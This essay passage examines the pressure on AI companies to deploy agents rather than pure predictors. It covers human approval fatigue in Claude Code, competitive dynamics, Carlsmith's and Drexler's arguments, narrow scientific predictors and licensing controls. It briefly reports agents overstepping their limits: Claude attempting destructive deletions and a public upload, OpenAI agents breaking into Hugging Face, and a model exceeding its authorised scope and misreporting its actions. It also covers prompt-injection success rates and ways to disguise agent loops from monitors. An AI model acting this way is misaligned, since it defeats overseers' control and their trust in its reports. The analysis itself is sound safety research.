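Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Claude Code is a programming agent that used to ask permission before running many commands, and users approved 97% of these requests. To find out how carefully people were reading them, Anthropic had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while an automated classifier caught 89%. There were only six cases in which a tester blocked a command that the classifier had allowed.

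The testers also became less careful, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic made the automated check the default for most subscribers in August 2026.

Anthropic sells the product, so it had a commercial reason to prefer this result. The testers also had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. But the fall from 17% to 5% is hard to explain by anything except people getting tired of reading requests. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. This fits the idea that people review better when they are asked less often about something more important, though plans may also be easier to disagree with than single commands.

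The classifier does roughly what LawZero wants its predictor to do as a guardrail. In this case, a better guardrail made it easier for a company to remove people, which let its agents run longer.

Over time, reviewers might also lose the knowledge they need. Branwen compares them to drivers who follow satellite navigation and no longer know the way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI weakens the abilities that good oversight requires, and that developers should treat reviewers' needs as seriously as agents' capabilities. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that companies that automate junior jobs stop training the people who would have become expert reviewers. Both arguments are plausible, but Anthropic's experiment does not test them because it measured only attention within a session.

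### How much work people hand over

Branwen writes that people really want to reach their destination without driving, not to get good driving advice from Google Maps. On this view, people settle for a forecast only until someone offers to do the whole job.

AI companies began selling agents on this basis in 2025. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects some of their statements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft made the "age of AI agents" the theme of its developer conference.

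Programmers have since taken up agents in large numbers. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. The value of a typical task, which Anthropic estimated from freelance job advertisements, rose by about 25% over the seven months. On GitHub, where programmers store and share code, the proportion of projects with coding agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

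Many of these users have also given up approving each action. Anthropic reported the following figures for Claude Code in its August 2026 announcement:

| Sign of delegated control | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written a rule letting some system commands run without approval | 49.5% |
| Users who had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands | 62% |
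| Interactive sessions that began with permission checks bypassed | 25% |

The first figure was growing by about one percentage point a week. Users did this before Anthropic changed the default, so the company was partly following its customers.

Anthropic had studied the same habits in February 2026. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, new users let Claude Code run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, and gave it more freedom as they gained experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the longest unsupervised stretches had passed 40 minutes. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often when something looked wrong, though The Decoder describes the increase as small. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching for problems.

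Anthropic used the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy models could handle and the autonomy people gave them. As evidence, it cited an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Given that failure rate, users may be reasonable to check in more often than every five hours.

The financial benefit of agents is harder to judge than how much people use them. Among business customers, people who switched to the automated check produced about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. But they may have been more productive already, and more changes don't always add more value. Software is also unusually well suited to agents because programmers can test the results and undo many mistakes. According to The Decoder's article on the February study, agents barely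 existed in other fields. Demand for agents is therefore well established among programmers, but less so among everyone else.

### Why one company's restraint may fail

Competition can push companies towards agents even if their managers would prefer a market without them. Imagine two companies, A and B, that can each sell either a predictor or agents. The numbers below are invented yearly profits in billions of dollars, after each company has paid for any accidents it is liable for.

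| | B sells a predictor | B sells agents |
|---|---|---|
| A sells a predictor | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 2, B earns 9 |
| A sells agents | A earns 9, B earns 2 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

A earns more by selling agents whatever B sells. It earns 9 instead of 6 if B sells a predictor, and 4 instead of 2 if B sells agents. The same is true for B, so both companies sell agents and earn 4, when they could both have earned 6 by selling predictors. This situation is known as a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out harm to other people, so agents could be very bad for the public without affecting either company's decision.

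A fine, insurance premium or legal liability for selling agents could change the outcome. If it cost a company more than 3 billion a year, the predictor would be the better choice whatever its rival did. If it cost between 2 and 3 billion, it would stop only one of the two companies from selling agents, because agents would still be the more profitable choice for a company whose rival didn't sell them.

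Demand could change it too. If most customers were happy with forecasts, the only company selling agents might earn 5 instead of 9. If both companies sold predictors, neither would then want to switch to agents alone. But each would still switch if it expected the other to, since it would earn 4 instead of 2. A rumour about a rival's plans could therefore end the arrangement.

The companies might also agree that each will hold back as long as the other does. Breaking the agreement would earn a company an extra 3 billion in the first year and cost it 2 billion in every year after that. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if the company values next year's profit at least 60% as much as this year's. If the rival takes two years to notice a breach, the figure rises to 77%. A breach could be hard to notice because a company can sell only forecasts while running agents internally. The agreement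 also has to include every serious competitor, or an outsider could collect most of the gains.

Events in August 2026 partly resemble this game. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some model work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down because its own safeguards were strong enough. Both companies were preparing to go public. OpenAI said it had stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August under stricter security requirements.

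OpenAI's pause is evidence that a company can slow down alone when a danger is concrete and the delay is short. We can infer little from it about whether a company would permanently stop selling agents while its rivals continued, because doing so would cost far more.

### Armies and AI laboratories

Armed forces face the same choice as companies, but their governments may fear losing a war rather than customers, and no court can fine both sides for deploying agents. Branwen describes how the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, while operational pressure was turning human control into a formality. By 2019, according to Branwen, Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people could audit only afterwards.

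*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, describes a theory that would explain this. In this theory, states that adopt technologies that increase their wealth and power tend to survive and expand, while states that refuse them lose influence, whether or not the technologies improve human welfare. The report suggests that such competition might override attempts to slow AI down.

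The theory describes a long-term tendency, and particular weapons may not follow it. Two automated armies might also start a war that neither government wanted. If both governments take that risk seriously, they will consider it much worse for both to deploy agents, which gives them a reason to negotiate that two competing companies may lack.

AI companies can also use agents to improve their own products. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that maintaining the historical growth in chip power now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. If an AI could do a researcher's work, a company could probably run 20 times as many copies within hours by moving computers from other jobs, or within weeks by installing new ones.

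Human approval would cancel much of this advantage. In the earlier example, each approval takes nine minutes and each machine step takes one, so one agent would need nine reviewers to keep working without waiting for approval, and a thousand agents would need 9,000. Genewein and colleagues point out that the agents would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

Using agents for AI research also makes restraint harder. A company that speeds up its research this year has a better model to do research with next year, so the reward in the payoff table for being the only company with agents could keep growing. Companies were already interested in this use in 2025. *Aren't AIs just tools?* recounts that two OpenAI researchers announced that July that they had used their latest agent to train a better version of itself, and one of them wrote that they were working hard to automate their own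 job.

### Carlsmith's three reasons

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more general case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), before most of this evidence existed. He asks whether people will build what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans, and have "strategic awareness", meaning they understand their situation well enough to see which routes to power are open to them. He gives three reasons to think people will.

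Carlsmith finds usefulness the strongest of these reasons. Selling a product or running an experiment requires using a model of the world to choose actions that lead to a good result, and a system that cannot do this is severely limited. Like Branwen, he thinks planning could help even a system that only makes predictions.

His next reason is that the available techniques may produce planners even for tasks that don't need them. The cheapest way to automate many different jobs might be to train one general planner and adapt it to each. Carlsmith compares this to a market for tables in which the cheapest wood is flammable. Carpenters have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much for fireproof ones.

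Finally, planning could arise as an unintended by-product of training, even in a system trained only to predict text.

Carlsmith qualified these reasons by noting that people have a poor record of arguing that an AI will need some ability for a task because humans use it. For example, it was unclear whether the AI systems of the time planned at all, though someone might have expected writing complex code or playing the strategy game StarCraft to require high-level planning. He also wrote that it would be a substantial comfort to learn that planners were not uniquely useful.

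The evidence since 2022 supports the first two reasons much better than the third. Programmers clearly find agents useful. The point about techniques has become stronger because, as Lambert reports, companies now use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. A customer who wants only a forecast will therefore usually get it from a model that has also learned to act. A developer selling a pure predictor would have to pay for a separate training run and compete against models whose cost is spread across many other uses. There is still little evidence that a model trained only to predict will start planning toward aims of its own.

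Genewein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about usefulness. They accept that an AI could reach superhuman performance without being an agent, and cite the Scientist AI as a proposed example. But they expect "economic and practical pressure to reduce human-in-the-loop oversight" to keep pushing developers towards autonomy, partly because human feedback is slow and expensive. They think the systems with the most impact will probably be fully autonomous agents. They work at a company that builds agents, so their judgement is informed, but they don't measure how strong the pressure is.

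### What holds companies back

Agents make mistakes that a predictor cannot make. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. In another session, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public website. The automated check stopped both, but it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

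Whether human review is worth its cost depends mostly on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour, so the 180 minutes of approvals in the twenty-step job cost $180. If one job in 1,000 contains a serious error and the reviewer always catches it, the approvals pay for themselves when such an error costs more than $180,000. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of serious errors, as Anthropic's testers did, the error would have to cost more than $1.3 million. A company building a prototype would drop the approvals. A hospital changing its patient records might keep them, or save money by having someone carefully check only the riskiest step.

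Security is another reason for caution. An agent that reads web pages may come across hidden instructions to send someone a password. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to test this in July 2026, found that such attacks succeeded in 19% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access, and in about 6% when an automated reviewer checked its actions. With the automated reviewer on, none of 720 attempts against three Claude models succeeded. The results suggest that companies can reduce this risk without giving up agents. But a successful attack on an agent still lets the attacker use everything the agent has access to, whereas an attack on a predictor could only distort its forecasts.

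OpenAI has cancelled a planned release because of safety problems. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its programming agent, Codex (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Its safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within the scope its users had authorised and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

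These are faults of an agent, and they matter commercially as well as for safety. Few customers want a coding agent that touches files it was told to leave alone and then misreports what it did. Carlsmith argues more generally that a system that does not behave as its designers intend is often less useful to them. The commercial incentive to sell agents can therefore also lead companies to keep a bad one off the market. But OpenAI responded with a newer agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, rather than by selling predictors.

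Some customers also want to decide how much control to give up. When Anthropic made automated checks the default for individuals and small teams, it left them optional for large companies at first so that administrators could review the change. This only delayed the change, since Anthropic planned to make the checks the default for large companies too.

The engineer Eric Drexler disputes that general AI has to be an agent. His 2019 report on AI services describes a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and then stop. One of these jobs would be developing new services, so the collection could keep learning to do more. People would combine the services as needed. Drexler argues that human oversight need not slow development much, because people can supervise the goals and results without approving every technical step.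 He accepts that others could still build dangerous agents, perhaps easily.

Drexler's model fits some work well, because advice is often enough when a decision is rare and important and someone has to answer for it. A surgeon who asks how likely an operation is to succeed will spend hours operating and must get the patient's consent anyway, so a few minutes reading a forecast hardly matter. The same is true for a government that will take years to choose where to build a flood barrier. Advice is a much poorer substitute for an agent when a job consists of thousands of small decisions, as programming and customer service do.

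Carlsmith doubts that dividing the work into services would always prevent the whole from becoming an agent. He imagines a company replacing its chief executive with several systems. One predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings, and another generates plans that score well on that prediction. A third estimates whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the plan into tasks for other systems. Together they plan and act to increase the company's earnings, even if no single system is trying to.

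People could take over one of these jobs, such as judging whether the plan is ethical. Carlsmith expects growing pressure to automate that job too, because as the other systems get faster, waiting for people will slow them down more. Drexler's reply about supervising goals and results weakens this argument. If a person approves only the overall plan, the delay in the twenty-step job is nine minutes instead of 180, so the company gains much less by eliminating the delay.

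## Narrow domain predictors and their use inside agents

Some of the limited services Drexler describes already exist. Scientists use AI systems that only predict the shapes of proteins or next week's weather, and these narrow predictors have shown no sign of pursuing goals. They prove that a predictor can be very useful without being an agent. It is much less clear that a predictor covering people, governments and other AI systems would be as safe.

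### Predicting the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the position of each atom from the amino acid sequence, with scores that estimate how accurate each part of the structure is.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on proteins whose shapes laboratories had already measured, adjusting the network to bring its predicted atom positions closer to the measured ones. The network also compares related proteins from many species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only alongside a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close together. Antibodies and their targets do not evolve together in this way, and *In silico discovery of nanobody binders to a G-protein coupled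 receptor* gives this as the reason AlphaFold predicts them less accurately.

In 2020, AlphaFold dominated CASP, a blind test on protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet released. John Moult, who co-founded the test, said that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction, as Randolph recounts in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*. Researchers still struggle to predict how proteins switch between shapes. But a prediction takes minutes or hours and gives biologists a starting point that might otherwise have taken months or years of experiments. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offers more than 260 million predictions for free. In September 2026 it added over 12,000 predicted pairs of viral proteins, partly to help researchers prepare for pandemics.

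DeepMind has since broken up the AlphaFold team, and other groups have taken the work further. In May 2026 the research institute Biohub released ESMFold2, along with predicted structures for 1.1 billion proteins. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports Biohub's finding that ESMFold2 beats AlphaFold 3 at predicting how proteins fit together. ESMFold2 builds on a language model that Biohub trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences, with amino acids in place of words.

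### Forecasting the weather

Traditional weather forecasts come from supercomputers that solve equations for the movement of air and heat. A machine-learning model is instead trained on past weather. It takes the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at points on a global grid and predicts the same quantities a few hours later, often six. To forecast further ahead, the software feeds each prediction back in as the next starting point, so a 60-day forecast takes 240 six-hour steps.

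Developers usually train these models on decades of *reanalysis* data, which are reconstructions of past weather that fill the gaps between observations. If $x_i$ is a recorded value and $\hat x_i$ is the model's forecast of it, a basic training penalty is

$$\sum_i w_i(\hat x_i-x_i)^2,$$

where $w_i$ sets how much each place and quantity matters.

A single forecast contains no probabilities, so newer models generate many possible futures. If a town gets rain in 140 of 200 futures, the chance of rain is 70%. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 produces hundreds of possible outcomes in under a minute on one chip. Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 takes less than four minutes to produce a 60-day forecast on a grid of about a million points. The European weather centre ECMWF uses AI models in its regular forecasting.

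Climate models have benefited less. They have to project decades ahead, to conditions unlike any in the training data.

### Why these predictors show no sign of agency

Narrow scientific predictors avoid the main ways in which language models acquire goals. They are not trained on text written by people with goals, and developers do not reward them for the effects of their predictions. Their predictions also do not affect the outcomes they predict, such as how a protein folds in the case of AlphaFold, or where a storm goes in the case of a weather model.

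Their outputs are limited in kind. A weather forecast may contain millions of values, but none is a sentence that could persuade someone or a command that a computer could run. Neither kind of model needs to represent people, or its own position as an AI with users and developers. AlphaFold does estimate its own errors, which is a very small amount of self-knowledge, but it can do this without any information about who will read the result.

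The weather model also shows that running in a loop does not make a system an agent. The software feeds the model's outputs back into it hundreds of times, but the system never chooses between actions. Each pass only extends the forecast by six hours.

None of this proves that these networks contain no hidden goals, but a hidden planner in one of them would have very little knowledge to plan with. For example, a network that has learned only about the atmosphere cannot work out how to mislead a meteorologist, because it has learned nothing about people.

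### What changes as the subject widens

Some of the properties that make narrow predictors safe would carry over to a general predictor, but others depend on the subject being predicted, so the safety of narrow predictors doesn't show that a general one would be safe.

| Property | Proteins and weather | A general predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train it on fixed records | Yes | Possible, if they avoid selecting it by its effects |
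| It outputs only numbers | Yes | Possible, but the questions can describe any plan |
| Events ignore the prediction | Yes | Not for markets, elections or medical treatment |
| Testers can check many clear results | Yes | Only for some subjects |
| It can do without a model of people | Yes | No |

A general predictor might return only a single probability, which is a smaller output than AlphaFold's. This gives limited protection against misuse, because a user can ask how likely a fraud is to succeed, then change the plan and ask again. The weather model cannot be used this way because it does not represent questions about fraud.

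Testing also gets harder. If a forecaster's 70% forecasts come true only 60% of the time, detecting the error takes about 90 independent results at the usual 95% confidence level. A weather service could collect that many within a year, but nobody could do so for the collapse of a particular military alliance. A general predictor could therefore have an excellent record on the questions people can check and still be unreliable on the most important ones.

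A predictor that covers people and AI systems also has to learn how they deceive and persuade. This knowledge does not give the predictor a goal, but if training did produce one, the knowledge would make that goal far more dangerous.

Good performance in science may not carry over to politics either. Stanford HAI observes that AI's clearest successes in science have come in fields with strong data infrastructure, such as structural biology. Politics has nothing comparable to structural biology's public archive of measured protein structures.

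The inference from narrow to general predictors is therefore reasonable for the training method but weak for safety as a whole, because much of AlphaFold's safety comes from its subject. The Scientist AI design needs contextualized data, consequence-invariance and a guardrail to get protections that a protein model has because it covers only proteins.

### Agents that call narrow predictors

A narrow predictor can still serve an agent. ESMFold2 predicts the structure that a sequence will produce, but researchers can also run the problem in reverse and search for a sequence that will produce the structure they want. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* describes how Biohub designed *binders*, proteins that attach to a chosen target, by optimising

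$$p(x,s)=p(s\mid x,t)\,p(x).$$

Here $t$ is the target protein, $x$ is the sequence of the new binder and $s$ is the structure of the two together. The term $p(x)$ favours sequences that resemble real proteins. The software starts with a mixture of possible amino acids at each position, then repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score until one sequence remains. This method uses no reinforcement learning. The aim comes from the search that people added, as it did with the robot planner that used V-JEPA 2-AC.

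Language-model agents now carry out the steps around such predictors. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* describes a 2025 system, the Virtual Lab, in which these agents tried to adapt *nanobodies* (small antibody fragments) to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. One agent acted as the principal investigator and set the agenda. Others took the roles of immunologist, machine-learning expert and biologist, and a critic looked for mistakes.

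The agents started from four known nanobodies and built a procedure for improving them:

1. A protein language model, ESM, scored possible mutations.
2. AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how each mutated nanobody would fit against the virus.
3. Rosetta, an established program for modelling molecules, refined the predicted structures.
4. A weighted score combined the results and ranked the candidates.

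This produced 92 nanobodies for laboratory testing. Two received most of the attention, a version of Nb21 and a version of Ty1, each with four mutations. The Nb21 version gained the ability to bind to the variants JN.1 and KP.3, and the Ty1 version to JN.1. Binding is an early step towards a treatment and does not show that a nanobody would protect a patient. But the agents had made progress towards a goal of their users by using predictors that had no goals.

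Newer agents give their tools more detailed instructions. In *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 researched 20 target proteins and wrote 200 specifications for binders, which specialised models then turned into structures. The best results came from a design model that accepted a wider range of instructions. However, success was measured by a predictor's confidence that the binder would fit, which is weaker evidence than a laboratory test. *VibeProteinBench* (2026) suggests that stronger agents differ from weaker ones less in their choice of tools than in whether they keep track of the design and check it against the requirements before submitting it.

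Some agents control laboratory equipment too. Stanford HAI lists ChemAgents, which used the language model Llama 3.1 to run chemical syntheses on a robotic platform. Connecting agents to structural biology tools is becoming routine. In October 2026 the Protein Data Bank, the main archive of measured structures, opened a service that lets AI agents search its records directly (RCSB PDB's *Announcing a New Beta MCP Server* (2026)).

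The same predictors that help an agent find a treatment might also help it design a toxin, if that were its aim. When the biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its biological safety filters turned off, the model excelled at running protein design workflows and reproducing published biological AI tools (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*). Restricting access to one narrow predictor would do little to stop a user whose agent could rebuild it.

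### An accurate risk score that harms patients

A predictor can do harm without any AI agent if people base decisions on its forecasts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) uses a hypothetical cancer hospital to show how this could happen.

A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients to relieve their symptoms. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts a lower chance of survival for them and doctors stop giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the doctors are withholding it from the patients it would help most.

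Here is the example with invented numbers, assuming half the patients have each kind of tumour:

| Tumour growth | Model's forecast of survival | Actual survival when everyone gets radiotherapy | Actual survival when doctors use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| All patients | 50% | 50% | 40% |

Out of every 100 patients, ten more now die within six months. Yet a common measure of accuracy improves. The *AUC* is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. For a model with only two possible forecasts, it is

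$$\text{AUC}=\tfrac12\left[P(\text{slow}\mid\text{survived})+P(\text{fast}\mid\text{died})\right].$$

When everyone gets radiotherapy, this is $\tfrac12(0.60+0.60)=0.60$. When doctors use the model, it rises to $\tfrac12(0.75+0.67)=0.71$. The model appears better at telling the two groups apart because the doctors have made the groups more different.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this will happen whenever a hospital that used to treat everyone restricts a helpful treatment to patients with good forecasts, no matter how accurate the model was beforehand. Their proof covers a simple setting with two groups of patients, a yes-or-no treatment and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. In their simulations, the harm did not require unusually large treatment effects.

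Checking the model's *calibration*, which means comparing its forecasts with actual survival rates, would reveal the problem here, because it predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But a common response is to retrain the model on recent data. The retrained model would predict 20%, doctors would keep withholding radiotherapy, and 20% would survive. The forecast would then be a fixed point, like the self-fulfilling forecast of a bank run, and the model would look well calibrated in the hospital's records.

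A hospital that judges a model by its accuracy might also make the opposite mistake and withdraw one that helps patients. Suppose a model correctly identifies people at high risk of a heart attack, and doctors give them a drug that prevents many of the attacks. The high-risk group's heart attack rate is then closer to everyone else's, so the model's AUC falls and it looks less accurate.

Real models have come close to causing this kind of harm. *The risks of risk assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that estimated the chance of dying from pneumonia, which doctors hoped to use to decide who could safely stay at home. It rated patients with asthma as low risk. Hospitals had given these patients intensive care, which was why so few of them died. Sending them home because of their low scores would have deprived them of that care.

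Another model, built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, gives one woman an 11% risk of heart disease if she takes blood pressure medication and 8% if she does not. Van Geloven and colleagues explain that people who take the medication probably had higher blood pressure to begin with, so the lower figure is no reason for her to stop taking it.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues' remedy is to forecast the outcome of each treatment as an intervention. For example, a doctor treating a patient with a fast-growing tumour would see a 40% chance of survival with radiotherapy and 20% without it. They recommend testing the model itself by giving it to randomly selected clinicians and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

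A more general predictor would not solve this problem by itself, because protecting a patient depends on which question the doctor asks. If the doctor asks only how likely the patient is to live for six months, the answer will depend partly on the treatment the predictor predicts the patient will get.

### General models that design proteins

General models are starting to do the work of narrow ones. In 2025, OpenAI was still training a specialised protein model, GPT-4b micro, which it describes in *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences*. In November 2026, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that OpenAI's general models could design proteins using reasoning and code.

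For the main laboratory test, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and had it design small binders for them. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* that 35 of the 322 tested designs (10.9%) bound to their targets. Success varied greatly by target, with 18 of the 35 successful designs binding to one target and only one binding to another, according to the Japanese site oaoage (2026) in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合*.

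Specialised systems have higher reported rates. RFdiffusion, an older model built for protein design, achieved 19% in its original paper. The Context's *Biohub's Protein World Model* (2026) gives a range of 36–88% for small binders designed with ESMFold2. These figures come from different targets and laboratory tests, so they do not show exactly how far GPT-6.2 lags behind these systems.

The general models did better on some other tasks. GPT-6.2 redesigned the parts of six nanobodies that attach to their target, and 70% of the 182 new sequences still bound. On a computer test of designing proteins around a required feature, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded in 43.7% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. The GPT-6 models were still weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, which was AlphaFold's original task. OpenAI also acknowledged that the models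 might have memorised parts of some benchmarks.

OpenAI has therefore shown that a general model can do specialised scientific design, but its best laboratory pipeline still relied on narrow models. For this argument, the trend matters more than which models currently perform best. If general models catch up, a laboratory that wants to design a protein will have less reason to maintain a separate predictor, and may instead use a model that can also write emails and run code.

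### The case for many narrow systems

One response to the dangers of general AI is to build many narrow predictors instead of a general one. Society would use separate models for proteins, floods and crop disease. Each would lack the knowledge to manipulate people or plan against them, and developers could test each one against clear results in its own field. Society could also tightly restrict the few dangerous ones, such as a model of how viruses spread between cells, without restricting others, such as weather models.

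Small models can perform better as well as being safer. Stanford HAI reports that a genomics model with 200 million parameters outperformed one with 40 billion, and that a protein model with 111 million beat the previous leaders on a standard benchmark. The evidence is mixed, however, because GPhyT, a model trained on many kinds of physics simulation, performed up to 29 times better than models specialised in one kind. GPhyT still doesn't model people, which is the kind of narrowness that matters for safety, so developers may be able to broaden a predictor within the physical sciences and keep most of the safety benefit.

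The main objection to narrow predictors is that users want one system. Their questions rarely fit within one science, and few of them want to find the right model, prepare its input and interpret a grid of numbers. A hospital manager, for example, may want to know whether a storm will leave the building without ambulances. One predictor gives each of the two access roads a 10% chance of flooding. The chance of losing both is 1% if the floods are independent, but it could be as high as 10% if the same river floods both roads. The manager needs another model of how the floods are connected, and then still has to guess whether the drivers will come to work.

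Engineers can solve the physical part by chaining narrow models together. A weather model generates 200 possible storms, a river model calculates the water level in each one, and a map shows which roads would flood. The fraction of storms that close both roads gives the right probability, because each storm affects both roads. None of these models needs data about people. The drivers' decisions are harder to predict, since they depend on their families, their pay and what they hear about the storm, and no archive of such decisions is comparable to the weather record.

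A language model could let users ask all their questions in one place by choosing which narrow models to call and explaining their answers. This is convenient, and it may be more accurate than relying on the language model's memory. The Protein Data Bank gives accuracy as a reason for opening its records to agents, because a model working from memory can make up details about a structure. But this setup brings back a general model trained on human writing and with reinforcement learning, and gives it very good scientific tools.

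How much safety remains depends on what that model is allowed to do. If it only translates a question into the required format and displays the result, fixed code can check each request and the user still makes the decision. If it also picks the next experiment and orders the materials, the narrow predictors have become parts of an agent. Users who find the translation helpful have an obvious reason to ask the model to take on these other tasks too.

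Narrow systems are therefore a good substitute for a general predictor when the question is about the physical world, records are plentiful and someone has time to interpret the answer. They work poorly for advice about business, politics or personal life, where a general predictor would be most useful and hardest to make safe.

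## Rules and funding that could keep a predictor from acting

If LawZero or another developer builds a safe general predictor, its owner, a customer or a thief could still run it as an agent by adding only a few lines of code. The owner can restrain customers through how it sells the predictor, but restraining the owner requires either law or an owner with different incentives.

### Selling answers instead of the model

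An owner can keep the predictor on its own servers and sell access through an interface. Customers send questions, get back probabilities, and have to stop when they reach a daily limit. How much this hinders an agent depends on how many questions the agent needs. With a limit of 100 questions a day, some of the earlier examples would work out like this:

| Use | Questions needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
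| A surgeon asks about one operation | 1 | Same day |
| The theatre program chooses among three actions | 3 | Same day |
| A guardrail checks 1,000 actions by another AI | 2,000 | 20 days |
| A robot planner like V-JEPA 2-AC's chooses one movement | 8,000 | 80 days |

The limit stops the robot but not the theatre program. It also stops the guardrail, which needs two questions per action because it compares the risk of harm with and without the action. LawZero's first product is supposed to be a guardrail, so LawZero would have to give high limits to customers who already run agents.

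Restricting the answers doesn't help much either. If the server rounded every probability to the nearest ten percentage points, the theatre program would get estimates of 30%, 40% and 30% for Thursday and would still email past customers. Delaying each answer by a day would stop a trading program but barely slow a marketing campaign. The owner could refuse all questions about the effects of actions, but doctors need those answers to choose treatments.

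Tight limits also cost money. Michael Cohen, a computer scientist at Berkeley, once proposed an AI that would work in a sealed room with one person and maximize only the rewards it received before the door opened. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said people could build such a system, but it could not interact with the economy at high frequency, which would make it inconvenient for some uses. A predictor that answers slowly or rarely would have the same drawback.

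### Licences and monitoring

A licence can forbid customers from connecting the predictor to software that carries out actions. This should work fairly well on large companies, which have money to lose and employees who might report a breach, but it would not deter someone who stole the predictor.

Such a rule is also hard to word. A ban on all automatic action would cover a flood barrier that closes when the forecast passes 80%, which seems a good use of a predictor. If the licence instead required a person to approve each action, a customer could pay someone to click "approve" all day. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that such approvals would stop few dangerous actions.

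The owner cannot see what customers do with the answers, so to enforce the licence it would have to detect loops from the questions alone. A loop tends to produce many questions about the same goal, each with a few possible actions and a history one result longer than the last. A guardrail produces similar questions, but about a harm instead of a goal. A customer could disguise a goal as a harm by asking how likely each action is to leave the theatre with empty seats, then choosing the action with the lowest probability.

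False alarms would be common as well. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 customers run forbidden loops, and the owner's software flags 90% of them along with 2% of everyone else. The software would flag 900 loops and 1,980 innocent customers, so more than two-thirds of the alarms would be false. Investigating every alarm might be worthwhile for a dangerous subject such as virology, but probably not for theatre tickets. Customers can also spread their questions over several accounts.

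### Keeping the weights secret

All of these controls depend on the owner keeping the predictor's *weights*, the numbers that the network learned in training, on its own servers. Anyone with a copy can ask unlimited questions, remove the guardrail and train the network further. Publishing the weights would therefore make the limits and the monitoring ineffective, and the owner could not recall the copies. A licence would still apply, but the owner would rarely learn of a breach.

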